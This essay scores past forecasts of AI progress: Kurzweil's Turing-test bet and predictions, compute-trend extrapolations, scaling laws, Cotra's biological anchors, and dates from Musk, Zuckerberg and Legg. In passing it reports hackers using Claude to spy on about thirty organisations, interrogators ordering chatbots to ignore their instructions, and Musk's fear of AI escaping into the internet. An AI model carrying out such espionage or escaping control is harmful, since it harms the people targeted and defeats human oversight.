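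The 2005 book also lowered Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing power a dollar would buy, but kept 2029 as the date for passing the Turing test. In 1999 he expected a thousand dollars to buy the power of a thousand brains in 2029. By 2005 he expected it to buy the power of about ten brains in the early 2030s. If the price of hardware determined the date, he should have moved it later.

Kurzweil's allowance for software is the weakest step. He argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that researchers quickly turned scans into working models, so they would understand the brain well enough by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this progress into years or compared it with the progress of hardware. Language models instead learned from huge amounts of text, without anyone having to copy a brain. The first complete wiring diagram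 of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, appeared only in 2024.

### The dates he repeated, and the bet with Mitch Kapor

In an October 2017 interview, Kurzweil called 2029 "the consistent date I have predicted" for an AI to pass a valid Turing test and so reach human-level intelligence, and he repeated his date of 2045 for the singularity. He expected people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and in 2016 he said that by about 2029 medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. None of these dates has arrived. In September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he was still holding to 2029.

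The Turing-test claim is the easiest to check because Kurzweil has bet on it. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) records Kapor's prediction that by 2029 "no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Each of three judges interviews one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in all. The judges must not know the people, and the computer may invent a life story. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The deadline is the end of 2029.

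These conditions leave a lot to luck. Suppose a machine were exactly as convincing as the people, so that each judge ranked the four at random and called the lowest one the machine. It would fool at least two judges 84% of the time but meet the ranking condition only 56% of the time. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the machine must pass. In a three-trial session, this machine would succeed 92% of the time if it had to pass only one trial and 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member, or people standing in for them, would have to decide how many passes to require.

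### Have machines already passed?

In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not try to claim his winnings. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Later claims have been much stronger. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then said which they thought was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added fifteen-minute games, and the newer GPT-5 won 59% of them.

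The programs needed the researchers' instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. The programs may not have needed the short time limit. Against paid online participants, Meta's Llama 3.1 won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* reached the opposite result. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified the computer. For comparison, they ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 interrogators were right. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, and told it to answer formally in no more than two sentences. The model's age and the required style could explain the result as well as the extra time could. Within the study,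 interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games.

| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes for both chats together | No limit; about 14 minutes on average |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and paid online participants | Members of a university, without AI experts |
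| People alongside the computer | Three | One | One |
| To pass | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of the people | Interrogators do no better than chance | Interrogators do no better than in the man–woman game |
| Result | Not yet held | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 passed | GPT-4-Turbo failed |

A two-hour interview would matter most if the judges used the time well. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or ordered the witness to ignore its instructions. A judge in the bet would have time to try all of these approaches and to return in the second hour to something the candidate said in the first.

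Other recent tests are no longer than these. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a program passed in Finnish, in a game where judges had to ask at least three questions. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues made the task harder by having a program imitate one of the researchers in chats of up to ten minutes with that person's friends and colleagues. The friends and colleagues chose the program over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real researcher over the program in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results are consistent with guessing.

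Researchers still disagree about whether any of this counts as passing, as Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?*. It doesn't count for the bet, but Kurzweil has three years left, and the best models are already much stronger than GPT-5. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning, which looks reasonable. His main risk may be that nobody trains a leading model to pass as human for two hours, since companies mostly want their assistants to admit they are AI.

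### The 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019

Few of Kurzweil's predictions from 2014–2020 have reached their target dates, so the best evidence about his method comes from his earlier predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he made with the same reasoning.

Stuart Armstrong, who had also worked on the database of AI predictions, organised volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the text for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. For 2019, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. More than half of these were "false", the lowest rating, a clearly worse result than for 2009.

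| Who graded | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A separate group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

Five of the 2019 statements were rejected outright by every volunteer who judged them. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. The volunteers gave their highest rating for accuracy to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue, which did not depend on a theory of computing. They also gave high marks to the prediction that people would use near-unbreakable encryption and still worry about databases tracking their every move, which was far less obvious in 1999.

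### What a thousand dollars bought

Kurzweil's hardware prediction for 2019 tests the price curve. He wrote that a $1,000 device, in 1999 dollars, would roughly match the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That price is about $1,530 in 2019 dollars and about $1,930 in 2025 dollars. The table counts only graphics cards, which is generous to the prediction because a working computer needs other parts too. It gives their speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and for the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that is often good enough for neural networks.

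| Card | List price | 32-bit calculations per second | Shortfall | 8-bit calculations per second | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, on sale in 2019 | $999 | 13 trillion | 1,500 times | 215 trillion | 93 times |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, on sale in 2025 | $1,999 | 105 trillion | 190 times | 838 trillion | 24 times |

So the prediction was wrong by a factor of between about 90 and 1,500. A lenient grader could accept the comparison with the brain, though not the number Kurzweil gave in 1999, because the 2005 book's estimates of the brain's speed go as low as 10¹⁴, which the 2019 card exceeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

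Kurzweil's curve held for the first ten years. He expected a thousand dollars to buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars passed that in 2008. His figure for 2019 required performance per dollar to grow 20,000-fold in a decade, or double about every eight months, and that predicted acceleration did not happen.

### How the same forecaster scored 86% and 7%

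Kurzweil's admirers often say that he is right 86% of the time. The figure comes from his own review of 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books. He called 115 "entirely correct" and 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off, for a total of 127. In an earlier count, in January 2010, he found only 108 predictions in the same book and marked 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct.

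The investor Peter Diamandis repeated the 86% and supported it with a link to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list as it stood at the time and gave it 7%. The list draws on several books and is not the set of predictions that Kurzweil marked at 86%. It probably also over-represents bold claims, since editors have little reason to record the obvious ones.

Armstrong's volunteers are a better check on Kurzweil's marking, because they graded the same chapter and found less than half of it true. Much of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives examples. He had said three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009 and marked himself correct, although a 2008 market study projected that they would make up only about 6% of non-memory chips by 2015. He defended a prediction about displays built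 into glasses by saying he had never claimed they would be common.

The score also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong.

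### Was he right but ten years early?

Kurzweil's defenders say that he gets the technology right but is a decade too optimistic, and some examples fit. He expected translation software for phone calls to be in common use by 2009, but it became good enough for ordinary conversation only around 2019 or later. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that several of the software predictions for 2019, such as glasses that caption speech, had come true only in the previous few years.

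Waiting longer will always improve his score, however, because most of the predictions stay true once they come true. Armstrong therefore proposed grading the 2019 list again in 2029, to test a ten-year delay, and in 2039, to test whether everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the ten-year delay a 15% chance of being basically right and the doubled timescale a 25% chance.

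Hardware already fits the second version better. If inflation-adjusted performance per dollar keeps improving at the rate between the two cards in the table, $1,000 in 1999 dollars will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2045, whichever kind of arithmetic one counts. That would be about 26 years late, a timing ratio of about 2.3. Life expectancy fits neither version. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, so the predicted date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. American life expectancy rose by about two years in total between 2001 and 2024.

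The Turing test, however, may not be late. A uniform ten-year correction would move it to 2039, which now looks much too pessimistic. If Kurzweil wins the bet, his Turing test date will be his most impressive prediction, since he made it when most researchers thought it absurdly early. But a win would not show that the price of computing can be used to predict such dates. The chatbots that come close to passing run on data-centre hardware that costs far more than a thousand dollars, and companies spent far more on computing to train them than the price curve alone would suggest.

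## Forecasts from training compute, 2018–2020

Kurzweil's curve shows how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys, so it leaves out how much people choose to spend. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published estimates of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for well-known systems since 2012. Training compute reflects both the price of computing power and the amount spent on it. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", reports that it doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go entirely by playing itself.

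When Amodei and Hernandez knew a network's design, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming the chips ran at about a third of full speed. The two methods agree to within 10% for AlexNet. Before 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as chips improved. Most of the growth after 2012 came from laboratories paying to use more chips at once.

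Amodei and Hernandez cautiously forecast that the trend could last "several more years" if there was enough money in it. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman went further, telling a US House committee that he expected it "to continue for the next 5 years" using only proven hardware (quoted in Carey, 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*).

### The 3.4-month doubling, extended to 2026

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train. The nine years to October 2026 are 108 months, so at OpenAI's rate:

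108 / 3.4 ≈ 31.8 doublings

1.6 × 10²³ × 2^31.8 ≈ 6 × 10³² operations

Measured growth has been much slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold annual growth from there gives about 4 × 10²⁷ by October 2026. The extended trend is therefore about 150,000 times too high.

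Most of that gap opened early. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* compares the trend with the largest experiments up to 2021 and finds less than one doubling in three years, compared with about ten at OpenAI's rate. By June 2023, when Brockman's five years ended, the trend required about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, had used about 2 × 10²⁵.

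The fast growth was partly a one-off. Two graphics cards trained AlexNet in under a week, and for the next few years a laboratory could multiply its compute by buying a few more cards and learning to divide the work between them. Once a run needs thousands of chips, another tenfold increase is very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

The transformer, the most important design of the period and the basis of today's language models, barely appears in these figures. In an appendix on results that needed little compute, OpenAI puts the training compute for *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design, at about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's.

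### Carey's cost ceiling

Ryan Carey's analysis, a guest post for AI Impacts in July 2018, asked how long anyone could afford the trend. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, or roughly ten times a year. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and set two ceilings:

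- A technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. Costs would reach that in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Costs would reach that in 5 to 6 years.

If special hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend in training compute could last another three or four years. Carey concluded that it would end within 3.5 to 10 years, and he called Brockman's forecast "bold".

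The trend ended, so Carey was right and Brockman was wrong. But Carey gave only an upper limit on how long the trend could last, and he said it might end sooner. It ended almost at once, when the largest runs cost a small fraction of $20 billion, so that ceiling can't have stopped it. His arithmetic is still useful with newer numbers. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If the largest run of 2025 cost $500 million, then at that rate the largest run would cost 1% of American output, now about $300 billion, in about 2030.

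Carey also compared the trend with the human brain. He multiplied a median estimate of the computing speed needed to simulate a brain, 10¹⁸ operations per second, by the eighteen years of a childhood to get about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend held, experiments would reach that size within 3.5 years. Grok 4 came close after seven years, a timing ratio of about 2. Reaching that size means less than it seems to, because estimates of the brain's speed ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. By the lowest estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already used more computation than a childhood requires.

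### Scaling laws

None of this shows what a model gains from more compute. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, gave a partial answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which shows how badly it predicts the next word (strictly, the next piece of a word). If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln(p), and the researchers averaged this over a large amount of text. When they used compute as efficiently as they could, the loss followed a power law:

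L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Similar laws linked the loss to the number of parameters and to the amount of training text.

These forecasts extrapolate performance from training compute instead of time. Brundage's Atari curves combined the effects of better methods and more compute. A scaling law separates these effects, so a forecaster can estimate the performance that a given amount of compute will produce.

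The 2020 scaling law relating a language model's loss to its training compute held well at first. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, used about a hundred times more compute than the models in the original fit, and its loss was close to what the law predicted. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

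A forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter version almost always did. Loss fell smoothly between the two sizes, and nobody could have predicted the jump in arithmetic from the loss curve. OpenAI later had some success predicting how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, but only on a chosen set of problems and using smaller models that could already solve some of them.

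Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how best to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Their results implied that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded in 2022 that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests with the same amount of compute. These results fit the general pattern Kaplan and colleagues had found, but showed that their exponents and advice needed correcting.

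### Gwern Branwen's scaling hypothesis

The writer Gwern Branwen drew a much broader conclusion from GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He argued that researchers already had designs general enough for intelligence, and that larger networks trained on more data would keep developing more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to predict the data well. He gave no probabilities or deadline for human-level AI, so the essay can't be given a Brier score or a timing ratio, but parts of it can be checked.

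He expected larger models to gain abilities they had not been specifically trained for, and to lose many of the weaknesses critics saw in GPT-3. Both happened within three years. He also thought that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling enough to match OpenAI's bet soon. Both could easily have afforded to move faster, but they took at least a year and a half after GPT-3. DeepMind announced Gopher, its first language model larger than GPT-3, in December 2021, and Google followed with PaLM in April 2022.

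It is less clear whether scale was enough. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The faster rise looks like a gain from a new method. A defender of Branwen could reply that the networks are of the same general kind and that reinforcement learning can also be scaled. His forecast is impressive, but it is hard to refute because its wording is loose enough to allow this defense.

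### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the same belief in scale to forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) defines this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described that change as economic growth becoming ten times faster. Cotra asked people not to share the report's conclusions widely, because it might contain errors and did not state her employer's view.

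Cotra asked when a project could afford to train a single transformative model. She first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. The brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she used it in six ways, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the median and weight for each.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
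|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
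| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word but could be months for running a business, in which case each training example would require millions of times as much compute. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

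For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, she raised the direct estimate, partly because engineers' first products are usually less efficient than nature's. The unadjusted estimate also implied a good chance that a model using as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would already be transformative.

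She then projected three curves. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed, up to a limit. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that, until it hit 1% of the largest economy's output. Combined with the anchors, these projections gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

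### One anchor worked through

A simplified version with only the medium-horizon anchor shows how the curves produce a date. It starts from Cotra's figure of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020, halves both the price of compute and the amount needed every 2.5 years, ignores her limit on how much algorithms can improve, and assumes the American economy grows 3% a year.

| | 2040 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
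| Spending on the largest run | $181 billion | $440 billion (the 1% ceiling) |
| Operations per dollar | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations a project can buy | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 4.5 × 10³¹ |
| Operations it needs | 1.2 × 10³² | 2.9 × 10³¹ |
| Result | 25 times too few | Enough |

So the model becomes affordable in about 2045. The full report's median is later because it also gives weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors, and to the possibility that training would take more compute than any of the anchors implies.

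### The inputs against the data

Transformative AI by Cotra's definition has not arrived, so her probabilities can't be scored yet, but her inputs can be. The next table uses measurements from Epoch AI and, for algorithms, the estimate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) takes from John Crox's review of such forecasts.

| Input | Cotra in 2020 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ operations (implied) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
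| Growth in operations per dollar | 32% a year | 49% a year since 2023 |
| Growth in spending on the largest runs | 41% a year after 2025 | 250% a year |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 26–41% a year | About 200% a year |

The figure for 2025 is remarkably accurate for a five-year forecast, but partly because two errors offset each other. Cotra later found that she had set the number of operations per dollar in 2020 nearly ten times too low. At the correct figure, her billion dollars would have bought about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, so companies probably spent a good deal less on a single run than she expected. The measured growth in spending mostly covers the years before 2025, when she also expected fast growth, so the spending comparison is not quite fair either. But Epoch AI expects the rapid growth to last until 2030, and there is no sign yet of the slowdown she assumed.

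Cotra's biggest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, meaning that the compute required had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative model. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies by a factor of ten between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve.

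This one input changes the forecast a great deal. If the simplified calculation keeps the study's 16 months, the date moves from 2045 to 2039. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the table, it moves to 2032. Crox made a similar correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model and also used newer compute figures, which moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

### Cotra's revisions

Long before these reviews, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median forward to 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

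Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for what a model would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could help automate the rest. Programming also suits short-horizon training, because there is a vast amount of code to learn from and much of the reasoning is visible in the code. She therefore gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute, including a new one based on scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain.

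She also had several smaller reasons for moving her dates earlier. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters expected. She now thought that profitable AI would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, which her simple trend lines had left out. But she was surprised, a few months before ChatGPT came out, that companies had not done more to sell language models, and she took this as a reason for slightly later dates.

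Cotra has kept revising her forecasts in the same direction. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year, and in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Cotra, 2026) she already calls her software engineering forecasts "much too conservative".

### Yudkowsky, Nostalgebraist and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that a brain's consumption can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The compute needed depends on which algorithms people find, and he expected them to find new ones well before a brute-force approach would work in 2050. He gave no date of his own, but he thought 2050 was too late.

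Alexander accepts that Yudkowsky was right about the direction but thinks the method did better than Yudkowsky claimed. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and progress has mostly followed smooth curves, as Cotra assumed. He thinks the strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median. He blames the algorithm estimate for most of the error.

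*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. It compares Cotra to an economist whose forecast gives a tenth of the probability to the Second Coming and a tenth to the arrival of helpful aliens. The middle of such a forecast would be untrustworthy even though the two extremes might cancel out. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is within a factor of about two, because the errors partly offset one another, but it fails when one of the guesses is unrelated to the quantity being estimated. The evolution anchor seems to be such a guess, since nearly all the computation it counts took place in the nervous systems of worms.

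The same post argues that reasoning models are the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only two or three times as many as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from something other than larger training runs. One commenter replied that letting a model think for longer gave about two years of progress almost free, but that it soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace scaling for long.

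It isn't yet possible to tell from the data whether algorithms or anchors caused more of the error. In the simplified calculation, assuming that algorithms improve threefold each year brings the date forward by 13 years. Keeping Cotra's assumption about algorithms and making the anchor 25,000 times smaller has the same effect. An error of that size in the anchor would be unremarkable, since the six medians differ by a factor of 10¹³. Nobody will know the right figure until someone trains a transformative model.

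Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, objected that the long report rested on one assumption, that chips would keep getting cheaper for decades. If computing becomes cheap enough, even a simulation of evolution is affordable. Chip prices have mattered less than this suggests, because spending has grown and algorithms have improved so much faster. Nostalgebraist's better objection, made almost in passing, was that little research supported the figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research said in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. A range that included threefold yearly gains from algorithms would have given a probability well above 8% for the years before 2030.

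### Money and brains

Forecasters who used training compute allowed for growing budgets, which account for most of the growth in compute. By Epoch AI's figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing. Together these imply 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured fivefold, and spending supplies about three quarters of it in logarithmic terms. Six years of better chips at that rate would give 11 times the compute for the same money, but training compute for the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. A forecaster who tracked only how much computing $1,000 buys would have had no reason to expect models trained with that much compute until decades later.

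The brain comparisons were much less useful. At the growth rates in the simplified calculation, about 33 years separate the lowest of Cotra's anchors from the highest, so depending on the anchor, the forecast could be almost any date in the first half of the century or soon after. The lifetime anchor already looks wrong. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2020 standards, twelve times that anchor, but economic growth is nowhere near ten times faster.

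Because Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, she counted an advance in AI training towards later dates. She had assumed, from Kaplan and colleagues' results, that a model 1,000 times larger needs about 250 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should have 1,000 times more, which quadruples the compute needed to train a model of that size. Readers objected that the discovery had made good models cheaper to train, and that a laboratory could always keep using the old method. They were right about the laboratories, which responded by training smaller models on more text and got better results for the same money.

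## Dates for human-level AI, and the sceptics' denials

Cotra published her inputs, so critics could find the ones that turned out to be wrong. Most people who predicted a date for human-level AI between 2014 and 2020 gave only a year and a sentence or two of reasons, so the scores for their predictions depend mainly on the exact wording.

### Musk's deadlines

Elon Musk's earliest date appeared in a comment he had meant as a private email to the founder of Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. The comment appeared on the site in mid-November 2014 and soon disappeared, but a forum thread, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserves the text. Musk wrote that the "risk of something seriously dangerous happening" was "in the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". He said he didn't mean narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and that only people in contact with companies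 like DeepMind, in which he had invested, knew how fast the field was moving. One reader suspected a hoax, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that Musk's spokespeople confirmed the comment.

The deadlines were November 2019 and November 2024. Musk predicted a risk, and a risk can be real even if nothing happens. Readers also disagreed about what "seriously dangerous" covered. One would have counted mass unemployment caused by simple bots, while others thought Musk meant AI that nobody could control. The comment supports the narrower reading, because it also mentions "digital superintelligences" escaping into the internet. Nothing like that happened by either date. The closest event was much milder and came ten months after the second deadline. In September 2025, by Anthropic's account, hackers it linked to the Chinese state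 chose about thirty organisations as targets and used Claude to do most of the work of spying on them.

Musk's July 2020 claim is easier to score. In an interview reprinted in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk*, he said that "we're headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans" and put this less than five years away. He based this estimate on his work with AI at Tesla. He also said that things would "get unstable or weird", which is too vague to score.

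The main claim's deadline was July 2025. That month, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But in August METR estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's best public model, succeeded only half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours. AI was far better than most people at some things and worse at others, so the claim was wrong, with a timing ratio of at least 1.3.

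Musk's predicted date has stayed about the same number of years away. In April 2024 he told an interviewer that AI would be smarter than any one person "probably around the end of next year" and smarter than everyone on earth within five years (Fortune, 2024). The first deadline has also passed. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tracks forecasts, quotes him as saying in 2026 that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence by 2031, again five years ahead.

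### Zuckerberg's four goals

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), wanted the company to get "better than human level" at vision, hearing, language and general cognition over the next five to ten years, according to a November 2015 *Fast Company* profile (quoted in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing*, 2015). Boys Who Cried AI dates the remark to 2016 and marks it wrong, mainly because of the general cognition goal.

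By April 2016 Zuckerberg had dropped that part. He told investors that computers could beat people at seeing, hearing and language within five to ten years, but that this "doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better" (BigDATAwire, *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says*, 2016). Two months earlier he had said that researchers were "nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works" (TechRadar, *Mark Zuckerberg on AI*, 2016).

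| Goal | Verdict at the ten-year deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Met on most readings | Chatbots write and translate well in dozens of languages |
| Hearing | Roughly met for speech | Programs transcribe accented speech in noisy places about as well as people |
| Vision | Missed | Programs beat people at sorting photographs, but in a September 2025 test the best model read 13% of clock faces correctly and people read 89% |
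| General cognition (2015 version only) | Missed or disputed | It depends on the definition |

The 2016 version was about two-thirds right and the 2015 version about half right. Both were goals rather than forecasts, though "I think it's possible" in the 2016 version comes close to a forecast. In July 2025 Zuckerberg went much further, saying superintelligence was "in sight", according to Fortune (2025).

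### Dates still open

Unlike Musk, whose dates move as time passes, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has kept the same date for longer than almost anyone. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He repeated the 50% estimate in 2023 and 2025, and 2028 is now two years away. He says he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil and concluding that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. By 2025 he was applying the forecast to "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do; manual skill isn't required.

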